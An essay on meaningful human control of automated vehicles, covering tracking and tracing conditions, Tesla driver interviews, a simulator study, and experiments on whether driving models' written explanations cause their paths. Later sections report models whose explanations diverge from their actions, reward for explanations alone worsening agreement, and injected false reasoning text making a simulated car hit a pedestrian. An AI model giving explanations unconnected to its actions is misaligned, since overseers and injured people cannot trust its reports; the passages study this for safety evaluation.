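A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false, and would still believe it in slightly different circumstances where it was true. Whether a system meets the condition therefore depends on how it would behave in other situations as well as on how it behaves in the actual one.

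Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A car that stays behind the cyclist could be right by the same kind of luck. An examiner could test what the car responds to by changing one fact at a time in a simulator. If the car tracks the cyclist's safety, it should leave more room when she starts to wobble. If it tracks the road authority's reasons, it should behave differently once the lines are gone and the road ahead is visible.

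No system passes every such test, so designers must decide how much responsiveness is enough for a given purpose. They can also make the task easier by changing the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it drives only in lanes that cyclists cannot enter.

### Tracing

Theories of responsibility often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person would be responsible instead.

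Autonomous systems involve many people, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widen the idea. At least one person who helps design or use the system must be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

It matters that the same person meets both requirements. Suppose a car's engineers know its cameras fail in low sun, but assume the driver is responsible for watching the road. The driver accepts this responsibility but thinks the cameras work in any light, and so lets the car drive toward a low sun. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between programmers and military commanders.

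Tracing is therefore meant to prevent accidents as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards. It applies to training, licensing and the division of work in a company as much as to software. Users of a system have a duty to check that it will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make this check reasonably easy.

### Control without a hand on the wheel

The strongest argument for this view is that people can control a vehicle without steering it. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) gives the example of a train passenger who plans to reach a certain place at a certain time and succeeds without choosing the route or the speed.

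Steering a car does not guarantee the kind of control people care about. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine Lucy, who distrusts her car's autopilot and drives home herself in thick fog. She does not see a wrecked car in her lane. An ordinary car would follow her steering and hit it. Hers swerves gently around it, because she also wants to get home safely. The car overrides her steering at that moment, but it is more responsive to what she wants than a car that only followed the wheel.

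More automation can therefore mean more human control, if it makes the car respond better to people's reasons. A car that brakes whenever the driver touches the pedal, but continues at full speed when the driver has stopped paying attention, responds only to the driver's physical input and not to the driver's reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find this fault in the Tesla involved in a fatal crash in 2016.

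Even with nobody driving, a car could in principle respond to people's reasons better than a drunk driver, who has both hands on the wheel but may respond to none of them. The car could respond to the passenger's choice of destination, the cyclist's movements and the road authority's reasons for the lines, while an engineer who understands its limits accepts responsibility for letting it onto that road.

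Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to the whole system of people, vehicles, roads and institutions. This is their reply to the objection that a car would need to understand human reasons to track them, which may be beyond its software. A car can respond to a road authority's concern about a blind bend by detecting the lines painted there, without knowing why the authority painted them. This works as long as the lines are in the right place. If the authority has straightened the bend and forgotten to remove them, someone in the system has to notice.

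### Veluwenkamp's argument that intentions are the wrong thing to track

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that much of this research rested on a misunderstanding of its central condition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count intentions, plans, goals, values and norms as reasons, and arrange them on a proximity scale by how closely they bear on behaviour. Simeon Calvert and colleagues, writing about convoys of automated lorries, used "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain what people do. A car that responds to such factors is tracking motivating reasons, or something close to them, and these can be mistaken, as when a passenger intends to hurry because he does not know that his meeting has moved to the afternoon.

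Veluwenkamp starts from the fact that meaningful human control gets much of its plausibility from theories of responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's. Those theories have to explain why a person with an irresistible addiction is not responsible for taking a drug. Such a person acts on motivating reasons, namely a desire for the drug's effects and a belief that taking it will produce them. But the person cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it, such as the damage to their health and friendships. Responsibility therefore depends on being able to respond to normative reasons. If meaningful human control relies on these theories, its tracking condition must concern normative reasons too.

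The conclusion seems right for traffic. A toddler at the kerb may intend to run into the road after a ball, and nobody wants the car to help with that. The car should respond to the fact that the toddler could be hurt, which is a reason to slow down, regardless of what the toddler intends.

But the conclusion could make cars overbearing. If a passenger asked to go to a bar when the balance of reasons favoured an early night, a car that drove the passenger home instead would be intolerable. Veluwenkamp's position does not require the car to do this, because an adult's choice of destination is itself a strong reason to go there, although that choice matters much less when it puts a cyclist at risk.

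Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves give a harder case. A commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They say that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. They use the case to show that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. If only normative reasons count, the weapon seems to fail the condition, because the facts weigh against the attack. It would then be outside meaningful human control even though the commander is clearly to blame.

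Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests a solution, because it requires only a capacity to respond to good reasons, and people often have this capacity without using it. If people had it only when they used it, no wrongdoer would be responsible. The commander could have recognized the reasons against the attack and called it off, so the commander and the weapon together had the capacity. The same is true of a passenger and a car when the passenger orders the car to squeeze past the cyclist. When a driverless car squeezes past her without such an order, we have to look for the capacity in the software or in the people who built and deployed it.

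### Veluwenkamp's argument about who is responsible

Veluwenkamp's other argument concerns the link between tracking and responsibility. It depends on a distinction between reasons that refer to the person who has them and reasons that do not. If someone has a reason to visit a woman because she is their mother, the reason is agent-relative, and a stranger does not share it. If the reason is that a visit would make her happy, it is agent-neutral, and anyone in a position to visit her has it. Classical utilitarians, who hold that people should produce as much happiness as possible, think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. The argument has three premises:

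1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this part.

Meaningful human control, as its supporters have presented it, is therefore incompatible with classical utilitarianism and every other theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

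Veluwenkamp supports the first premise by returning to the problem the theory was meant to solve. A drone that always chose the option with the fewest casualties would meet a worthy standard, but if it killed someone unjustly, we could not tell from that standard who was responsible. For the second premise, he cites Calvert and colleagues, who wrote that drivers are fully responsible for a vehicle to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. The third premise follows from what agent-neutral reasons are. If the danger to the cyclist is equally a reason for the passenger, the engineer and the lawmaker, then a car that responds to it is not responding to any one of them in particular.

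Veluwenkamp sees three options. Supporters of meaningful human control could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit a design framework to one side of a long dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. He prefers to give up the second premise. The tracking condition would then specify how the system should behave, and only the tracing condition would determine who is responsible.

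The third premise is open to some doubt, because people who share a reason may differ in whether they can act on it. Everyone has a reason to want a car's brakes checked, but only the mechanic who has the car in the workshop can check them. This difference helps to settle who is responsible if the brakes fail, but it does so through the mechanic's knowledge and opportunity, which the tracing condition covers.

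The second premise fails for cars for a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on whether utilitarianism is right. A car that gives a cyclist two metres of space is responding to her reasons, but she is not responsible for how it drives. The mistake is easy to miss in the debate on weapons, because the people whose reasons a weapon should track are mostly those who design and deploy it. In traffic, many people's reasons count only because the car might hit them. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is therefore the right one for cars.

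If a car has to respond to normative reasons, and these are largely the same for everyone, tracking requires much the same behaviour as the view that puts moral values first. The two views still differ in two ways. First, some reasons depend on particular people, such as a passenger's choice of destination or a cyclist's dislike of having a car behind her. Second, the tracing condition requires a responsible person who understands the car, and a car could distribute risk perfectly even if no such person existed.

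### What Tesla drivers reported

Suryana tried to measure both conditions in practice by interviewing 103 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving Beta. Both systems are level 2, so the driver had to supervise them constantly. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average, and 99 were usable.

For the study of tracking, Suryana searched the transcripts for passages in which drivers mentioned accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane together with words about safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Added up over the four tasks, the passages divide as follows:

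| How the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Did not trust the car | 1 | 9 |

A driver's feeling of safety is poor evidence that the car is tracking the driver's reasons. Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car was doing what they wanted, but in 13 passages they felt safe when it was not. Some said they could easily take over. Others assumed the car knew better. One driver's car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later.

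The strong pattern in the table is partly due to the method. The researchers inferred both what the car did and how the driver felt from the same remarks, and a driver who complains about sudden braking is likely to describe both at once. The study also measured the kind of thing Veluwenkamp warned against. If a driver had wanted the car to drive right up behind a cyclist and it had done so, the study would have counted this as successful tracking.

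A further analysis of the same interviews partly corrects for this by adding the manufacturer's point of view. Suryana compared drivers' accounts of four safety features with Tesla's descriptions of what the features should do. In more than 80% of the passages about lane-keeping and blind-spot monitoring, the feature worked as described and the driver was satisfied. Results were more mixed for emergency braking and collision warnings, which drivers praised for preventing crashes, but they also reported braking for obstacles that did not exist and a failure to react to debris on a motorway. Drivers sometimes disliked a feature even when it worked as described, as when a car braked hard for a vehicle turning about 200 metres ahead. No driver was content with a feature that did not work as described.

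Suryana assessed tracing by treating the driver as the responsible person, because Tesla's terms do. The study examined whether drivers knew that they had to stay alert with their hands on the wheel, whether they were ready to correct the car, and whether they accepted responsibility for it. Thirty-nine drivers described keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 described keeping one hand on it. Some let a hand hang from the wheel so that the sensor would detect its weight. Nineteen explicitly accepted that they had to maintain control and responsibility, and one said that blaming Autopilot would not work in court.

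Drivers' attention depended on how much they trusted the system. Many stayed alert with Full Self-Driving Beta, which made more mistakes, but relaxed with Autopilot on motorways. One admitted to looking at the scenery. Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly for their safety scores, so they were probably more careful than most drivers. Suryana concludes that the two systems are not fully under meaningful human control.

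These results suggest that the two conditions can work against each other. The better a car tracks the driver's reasons, the less the driver watches it, and the less prepared the driver is to take the responsibility the terms assign. According to one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation, human operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Maintaining that perception would be a strange aim for a safety technology. It seems better to assign responsibility to someone whose attention does not depend on perceiving danger, such as an engineer who decides where the system may operate.

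The study could not show whether such a person already existed at Tesla, because it interviewed only drivers. The tracing condition requires just one suitable person, so the drivers' inattention does not prove that nobody meets it. But if the engineers understand the system's limits and regard the driver as responsible for them, that is the gap Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described.

### A simulator test of behaviour and perception

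Interviews are slow, so a regulator would find it convenient to measure meaningful human control from a car's own data. Suryana and colleagues tested whether this is possible in a simulator study with 24 drivers. The drivers wore virtual reality headsets and travelled along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, repeatedly overtaking slower traffic. Each drove once manually and eight times with automation. In every automated drive, the software at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider.

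Half of the automated drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the software could turn the wheel at the same time and each sensed the other's force. The other half used traded control, in which a firm push by the driver switched the software off for a second, and it then gradually took over again if the driver let go. After each drive, participants rated on a ten-point scale, among other things, whether they had sufficient control, whether the car had understood their intentions, and whether they felt responsible. The researchers compared these ratings with measurements such as reaction time, steering force and the number of takeovers.

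Drivers felt more in control when they shared the wheel with the software, by about one point out of ten, but their sense of responsibility hardly differed. The researchers had predicted 15 links between particular measurements and particular ratings, and only one held: the more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood them. The researchers had expected felt responsibility to rise with the number of takeovers and with how far the driver departed from the software's path, but neither prediction held. Drivers even tended to report more control when they reacted more slowly to the failure.

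Suryana concludes that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The experiment is modest evidence for this. One link out of 15 is a weak basis for measuring tracking, and 24 people aged 23 to 36 from a university community are too few to rule out a weak link with responsibility. The researchers also told participants that they remained responsible for safety, which may have limited how much their ratings varied. A wider search of the data found a few links with felt responsibility within each steering arrangement, but it compared nine measurements with seven ratings, and about three of those 63 comparisons would look significant by chance.

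A better reason to accept the conclusion about tracing is that two drivers can make the same correction at the same moment, although only one of them understands what the software cannot detect. The person who meets the condition may also be in an office far from the vehicle, and steering data would not show what that person knows. An investigator would have to interview people and examine contracts, training records and safety reviews. Asking drivers to rate how responsible they feel would not replace this work, because a driver can be responsible without feeling responsible.

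### Who counts

The tracking condition refers to the relevant reasons of the relevant people but does not specify who these people are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this, and their definition requires only that the people be human. A car could therefore respond perfectly to the reasons of its passenger and manufacturer, pass half a metre from the cyclist, and arguably still be under meaningful human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also worry that a vague idea of relevance could lead to arbitrary and morally problematic designs.

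Mecacci and Santoni de Sio respond by offering a way to map people's reasons, which helps a designer notice whose reasons a car is ignoring but does not determine whose should prevail. In another of their stories, John is on his way home, tired, when his car comes to the scene of a crash. He tries to accelerate past it, but the car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. It puts the victims' interests and the legal duty of rescue ahead of John's plans. They say that they are not necessarily recommending such a car, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a vehicle should track.

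One can defend this openness by treating meaningful human control as a necessary condition for an acceptable car and leaving the rest to ethics and politics. Requiring governments to answer to voters is useful even before anyone has settled the voting age, but it would be of little use if the government could decide who may vote. Similarly, the tracking condition protects the cyclist only if someone other than the manufacturer decides that her reasons count.

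Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a partial answer for traffic. They think a car should always follow the traffic rules set by public authority, and sometimes unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, but possibly not an individual driver's own reading of them. This would keep the car behind the cyclist. However, the idea of tracking does not imply that public rules should take priority. That priority needs the kind of support that defenders of traffic law offer, such as the fairness of a common procedure.

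There is also a moral case for counting everyone the car puts at risk. The passenger chose the car and can choose another, whereas the cyclist has no say in which car comes up behind her. This argument includes her among the relevant people, but does not determine how much weight her reasons have against the passenger's. Later methods for scoring trajectories by people's reasons also need such weights. One designer might think that the passenger's lateness should never count against the cyclist's safety, and another that it should count a little, yet each could build a car that meets both conditions.

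## Whether a vehicle can act for reasons of its own

When a child runs into the road, the danger to the child is a reason to brake, and the engineers who designed the car's braking software had that reason in mind. Philosophers disagree about whether it can also be the car's own reason for braking. The principle of meaningful human control leaves this open, because it requires only that the car respond to human reasons and that a person remain responsible.

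Doing what reasons require is different from acting for those reasons. Immanuel Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price, but only to protect his reputation. Two drivers may both stop for a child, one to avoid hurting the child and the other to avoid denting a new car. Both do what the child's safety requires, but only the first acts for that reason. The second might not stop if driving a fully insured rental car.

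A reason can cause an act without the agent acting for that reason. Suppose the sight of a child in the road startles a driver so badly that her foot slips onto the brake. She stops because of the child, but to stop for that reason she would have to treat the danger to the child as favouring braking, which would make it her motivating reason. Detecting a child reliably causes an autonomous car to brake, so the dispute is about whether anything in the car amounts to treating the danger as a reason.

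### The argument that machines cannot act for reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that machines do not act for reasons of their own. They make two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a computer to follow. They cite John Stuart Mill, who thought that rules of conduct always need exceptions, and more recent philosophers who think that good judgement consists in seeing what matters in a situation. A machine without such judgement would make moral mistakes even when it had the facts right.

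This objection has lost some of its force since 2015. The machines Purves and colleagues had in mind had narrow skills and could not diagnose a patient or hold a conversation. Many driving systems now learn from examples instead of following written rules, and some are built on language models that can discuss a moral problem at length. One can still doubt that these systems exercise moral judgement, but no longer just because the rules are hard to write.

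The second objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Davidson holds that acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, while Scanlon thinks it requires something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the act. For Mark Schroeder, the fact must strike the agent as salient when the agent deliberates. Purves and colleagues think that computers have none of these states, so a weapon that spared a civilian would do the right thing, but not for the right reason.

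Purves and colleagues imagine a sociopathic soldier who follows the laws of war perfectly but is indifferent to the moral reasons behind them, and a racist who enlists to kill members of a group he hates but attacks only legitimate targets. Armies cannot keep out every such person, but a policy of recruiting them would seem wrong. Purves and colleagues conclude that when someone decides whether people live or die, the motive matters as well as the behaviour.

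The racist soldier is a poor comparison for a machine, because he has a bad motive and a machine may have none. The sociopath is a closer one. But people may be uneasy about him because they suspect he will behave badly in some situation the example leaves out, even though it stipulates that he won't. They may also think that he ought to care because he is human, which they would not expect of an inanimate thing such as an avalanche.

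### How far the argument applies to cars

A weapon is built to attack people and a car to carry them, so a car much less often has to decide who will be hurt. But this is a difference of degree, because a car also distributes small risks whenever it chooses its position in a lane. If motives matter when a weapon selects a target, they should matter somewhat when a car decides how closely to pass a cyclist.

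Purves and colleagues consider their objection a strong pro tanto reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but they do not think it rules out either machine, because a large enough improvement in behaviour could outweigh it. They expect driverless cars to do better than people mainly by making fewer mistakes about facts and in carrying out manoeuvres. If the cars prevent most serious injuries, as the Waymo figures suggest, it is hard to believe that their lack of a motive would justify keeping human drivers.

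Purves and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of the argument. Unlike an ordinary landmine, which kills whoever steps on it, a mine that could recognize and spare civilians would be open to an objection because it chooses whom to kill. The same objection would count against a car that chooses which way to swerve, but not against one that always drives straight on. Since the child is better off with the first car, the objection must be about what kind of agent should make such a choice, rather than about the child's interests.

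### Giving a machine an explicit set of reasons

Other researchers try to build machines whose decisions depend on reasons in a way that people can inspect. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), Baum, Dargasz and colleagues start with an agent that learns from rewards and add a module containing reasons and a ranking of them. They illustrate the design with a simulated robot that must carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water. The robot can wait, pull someone out, or push past a person on the bridge, who then falls in.

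The module contains two rules, of which the second has priority:

1. If a person is on the bridge, wait.
2. If a person is drowning, rescue them.

At each step, the module checks which of these facts hold and whether any action would satisfy every rule that applies. If a person on the bridge is blocking the way to someone who is drowning, no action satisfies both rules, and the rule about rescue defeats the other. The module then removes every action that does not contribute to a rescue, and the robot takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

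For the car behind the cyclist, a rule to avoid a fallen cyclist could rank above a rule to stay within the yellow lines. The passenger's lateness would affect only the reward, so it could never make crossing the lines permissible.

The robot does not need a complete set of rules from the start. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge", who may be a person, tells it what it should have done and which fact was the reason. The robot then revises its rules or their ranking. Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if it is supported by the reasons the agent has, and externally justified if it is supported by the reasons that actually exist. A car that has not detected a motorcycle in a dip could be internally but not externally justified in pulling out.

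This design answers part of the sceptical argument. The startled driver's foot slips without any judgement about what the child's presence gives the driver reason to do. The robot rescues a drowning person because a rule links the danger to the rescue, and that rule can defeat other rules or change after criticism. A sceptic can reply that the rule is only a symbol, which means "drowning" to the programmers and nothing to the robot. But the robot applies the symbol to drowning people and rescues them as a result, so the symbol functions much like a belief. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to know why the machine acted and how to correct it.

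Baum and colleagues also give the robot the morally relevant facts and the actions that would satisfy each rule, which a car would have to work out from camera images. If two conflicting rules have no ranking, the robot chooses at random between the resulting sets of obligations. The 2024 paper left the evaluation to later work. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the same approach, with agents that recognize normative reasons and infer obligations from them.

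### Driving models that write out their reasoning

Some recent driving software produces reasons in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and generates text and a trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one that first writes a short explanation, for example that the vehicle will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. A second component then uses the network's internal record of the images and text to generate a trajectory for about the next six seconds.

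The model learns to write these explanations from recordings of human driving. An annotator watches two seconds of video and marks whatever might influence the driver. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list, and writes an explanation that connects the decision to those influences. To label clips on a large scale, NVIDIA has language models such as GPT-5 follow similar steps. Nobody asks the driver, so the training texts are an observer's guesses about why someone else braked or steered, and the model learns to produce similar guesses about its own path.

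In a later stage of training, the model gets rewards for its output. One reward depends on how well its explanation matches the reference text, as judged by another language model on a scale from 0 to 5. A second depends on whether the path agrees with the explanation. Simple rules translate the path into actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate" and compare them with the text. NVIDIA tested combinations of rewards on a small version of the model:

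| Training | Grade of explanation | Agreement with path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Rewards for explanation and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Rewards for explanation, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its explanations, they improved but matched its driving less often. A reader who saw only the explanations would have thought the model was getting better at explaining itself.

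Learning to write explanations also reduced the model's path error in difficult scenarios, to about 12% below that of a model that had learned only to generate paths. But this does not show that the explanation causes the path on a given occasion. Practice in describing hazards may improve how the network processes images, and that benefit would remain even if the text did not affect the path.

### Tests that change the text

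The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which is to remove a critical object from the written reasoning and check whether the trajectory changes in a predictable way. Several groups ran experiments of this kind in 2026, mostly on Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo 1.5, and the unrelated model ORION.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the models' explanations while the models drove in a simulator. On an empty road, a false statement that a car was ahead shortened the path that Alpamayo 1.5 planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These effects accumulated, and after six seconds of driving with the false text, the vehicle was about 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The text therefore influenced the driving in the direction its meaning suggested.

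ORION behaved very differently. When the researchers inserted one of its own explanations at every step, the planned path became 0.44 metres shorter. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the meaning of the text did not explain its effect on the driving. Yet ORION's driving usually agreed with its explanations, more often than Alpamayo's did. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and path agree because both respond to the same images.

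*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real roads to test whether changing the meaning of a model's explanation affects its driving more than a harmless rewording does. When Alpamayo 1.5's explanation was rewritten to state a different decision, its path moved on average 0.64 metres more than after a harmless rewording, which was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Two other models, ORION and AutoVLA, responded more when the text was removed or replaced with filler than when its meaning changed.

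Both studies suggest that meaning affects Alpamayo 1.5, but they differ on how much. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator probably exaggerates the effect, because Alpamayo learned from real footage and may rely more on text when the images look unfamiliar. By contrast, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictory explanations did not change Alpamayo 1.5's path, but it tested this in only one scene, so the other two studies are better evidence. In a separate comparison of 13 models, *CausalDriveBench* found almost no correlation between how well a model answered questions about causes in traffic and how accurately it planned a path.

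### Why a convincing explanation may be wrong about the cause

A child in the road can cause a model both to write "slow down for the child" and to slow down, even if the sentence has no effect on the braking. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on camera images with added noise or altered brightness. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that the path changed 5.3 times more when the explanation also changed. This could be because the explanation controlled the path, or because the altered images disrupted both.

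A model's path can also match its explanation often even when the explanation's meaning has little influence on the path. Manalu and colleagues looked at scenes in which a model's explanation mentioned going left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of recordings, although changing the meaning of its text had little effect. Alpamayo 1.5 was more sensitive to meaning, but its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance.

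The figure for Alpamayo may understate how well its driving matches its explanations. A car that moves slightly left within its lane will still end up to the right of where it was pointing if the road bends right. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks of agreement worked better when they took the lane's shape into account. They also judged 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations by hand and considered a third unreliable, mostly because the text described something the images did not support. The path followed 74 of the 100 reliable explanations.

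More training does not necessarily solve this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports that training a model for accurate paths gave the best paths, but raised the share of fully consistent outputs only from 28% to 43%. Training with another model judging the reasoning raised the share to 58%, with slightly less accurate paths.

Making the text control the driving creates a different danger, because the vehicle can then act on a mistaken explanation. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb in the simulator and made Alpamayo 1.5's explanation state that the road was clear. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when it wrote its own explanation. It still stopped for a car that blocked the lane.

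None of these results shows that a model cannot act for reasons. A human driver can brake for a child without putting the reason into words, and may explain it wrongly afterwards. Similarly, a child's presence could affect a car's path whether or not the car's explanation does. An experimenter can investigate the child's effect by removing the child from the images. Manalu and colleagues removed other objects and found that those objects no longer appeared in the models' explanations. But in one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from moving right around a truck to moving left away from another vehicle, while the car's path stayed almost the same.

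### What depends on the answer

Whether a car ought to brake for a child does not depend on whether the car can act for reasons. The child's danger is a normative reason to brake in either case, and if two cars behave identically in every situation, the child is equally safe with both, even if only one can act for reasons.

Blame depends more on whether a vehicle can act for reasons of its own. It makes little sense to resent a car that cannot recognize that it has done wrong. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would nevertheless need to respond appropriately when people blame them. A car could do this in a limited sense by changing its behaviour after a complaint, much as Baum's robot does after the moral judge corrects it. Blame would then be useful as feedback, but that would not show that the car deserved it or excuse the company that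 built the car.

People injured by a car have a strong claim to know why it acted as it did. Suppose a car hits a cyclist and its log contains the sentence "Nudge left because the lane is clear." The company should not present this sentence as the cause without testing it. Investigators could replay the recording with different text, and then with the cyclist or the lane markings removed, to see which changes would have altered the car's path. Their findings could explain the crash even if everyone agreed that the car had no beliefs.

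Regulators can likewise certify a car without deciding whether it has a mind. They need to know how it behaves across many situations, and to examine its explanations only if the manufacturer relies on them as evidence of safety. This is a practical concern because NVIDIA advertises Alpamayo 2 Super as reasoning in a way that developers can "inspect, validate and trust". The company released the model's weights in August 2026, according to its *LLM Info*. The experiments on Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 do not show whether this larger model's explanations are more faithful.

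An explanation can be useful for safety even if it does not cause the path. Yu and colleagues examined 100 reliable explanations and found that 27% of the paths that departed from their explanations were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that followed them. A mismatch could therefore prompt a backup system to slow the car down, though this check would have missed two of the nine unsafe paths because they agreed with their explanations.

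Better experiments could change some people's minds about whether a car acts for reasons. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes testing whether an artificial agent keeps helping others as it loses more by doing so, and comparing this with how it responds to losses when nothing moral is at stake. For a car, the loss could be the passenger's delay. If the car gave a cyclist two metres however late the passenger was, but passed closer to a plastic bag as the delay grew, this would suggest that it treated the cyclist's safety as a special kind of reason. If it kept the same distance from both, it might simply be inflexible. The 2023 experiments tested only the helping behaviour, so they could not rule out that their own agents were simply inflexible.

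Such results would matter most to people who think that to have a belief or a motive is to respond to the world in a sufficiently rich and consistent way. They would do less to persuade Purves and colleagues, who think that acting for a reason requires a mental attitude that computers lack. Changing their view would take a theory of what these attitudes are and evidence that a car's internal states qualify. Defenders of explicit reasons face a simpler test. If a car behaves the same after someone deletes the rule about children, that rule was not its reason for braking.

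## How long-term guides differ from immediate considerations

Long-term guides, such as values, laws and social norms, hold across many trips, while situational considerations are facts about the current scene, such as a gap in traffic or a cyclist's wobble. For example, a rule about braking for children may stay in a car's software for years, but any one child is in front of the car for only a few seconds. A car needs both because the facts determine which manoeuvre the guides favour. The line between them is hard to draw because some things seem to fall in the middle, such as a passenger's plan to be at the office by nine, which lasts for one trip.

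Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place guides, plans and momentary intentions on a single proximity scale by how closely they bear on what a vehicle does, from values and norms at the distal end to the intention to brake at the proximal end. They call everything on the scale a "reason", drawing on the philosophy of action, in which intentions, plans and norms can all help explain what someone does.

### Building the scale

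In 1985, the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three tasks. Strategic planning sets the destination and route. Tactical manoeuvring covers responses to traffic along the way, such as overtaking or accepting a gap at a junction. Operational control consists of steering, braking and accelerating. Each task limits the one below it. The route determines whether the car meets a particular cyclist, and the decision to overtake determines which way the driver steers.

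Engineers and regulators still divide driving in this way. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of automation, classes steering and speed control as operational, planning manoeuvres and signalling as tactical, and watching the road and responding to it as both. Together these functions make up the "dynamic driving task", which excludes strategic choices such as the destination. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. Manufacturers will have to show that a system can handle all tactical and operational tasks while complying with traffic rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

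Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think Michon's scheme alone makes control too easy to achieve. A passenger might count as controlling a car merely because it is heading for the right office, even if the passenger has no idea how it drives.

They therefore add ideas from the philosophy of action. Michael Bratman distinguished intentions for now from intentions for later, which Alfred Mele calls proximal and distal intentions. A passenger who decides on Monday evening to be at the office by nine on Tuesday has a distal intention. Because of it, the passenger sets an alarm and turns down a breakfast invitation, and colleagues can rely on the passenger being there. Distal intentions usually belong to plans, which coordinate what a person does over time and with other people. Distal intentions correspond to Michon's strategic task, while proximal intentions, such as the intention to brake now, correspond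 to operational control.

Neither Michon nor Bratman's distinction covers reasons that come from outside the driver's own plans. To include these, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio draw on Joseph Raz, who suggested in 1975 that rules and norms can be reasons for action. They think norms work much like plans, coordinating and structuring more immediate intentions. Double yellow lines organize everyone's driving, just as the plan to be at the office organizes one passenger's morning. They therefore place norms and values above plans on the scale.

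The cyclist case has something at every level:

| Level | In the cyclist case | Who typically holds it | A fact that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value or law | Protect life; do not cross the lines | The public, lawmakers, the road authority | Drivers cannot see far ahead on this stretch |
| Trip plan (strategic) | Reach the office in time for the meeting | The passenger | The meeting starts at nine |
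| Manoeuvre (tactical) | Overtake the cyclist or stay behind her | A driver, or the designers of the planner | The opposite lane is empty |
| Control (operational) | Steer, brake or accelerate | A driver, or the designers of the controller | The cyclist is drifting towards the middle of the lane |

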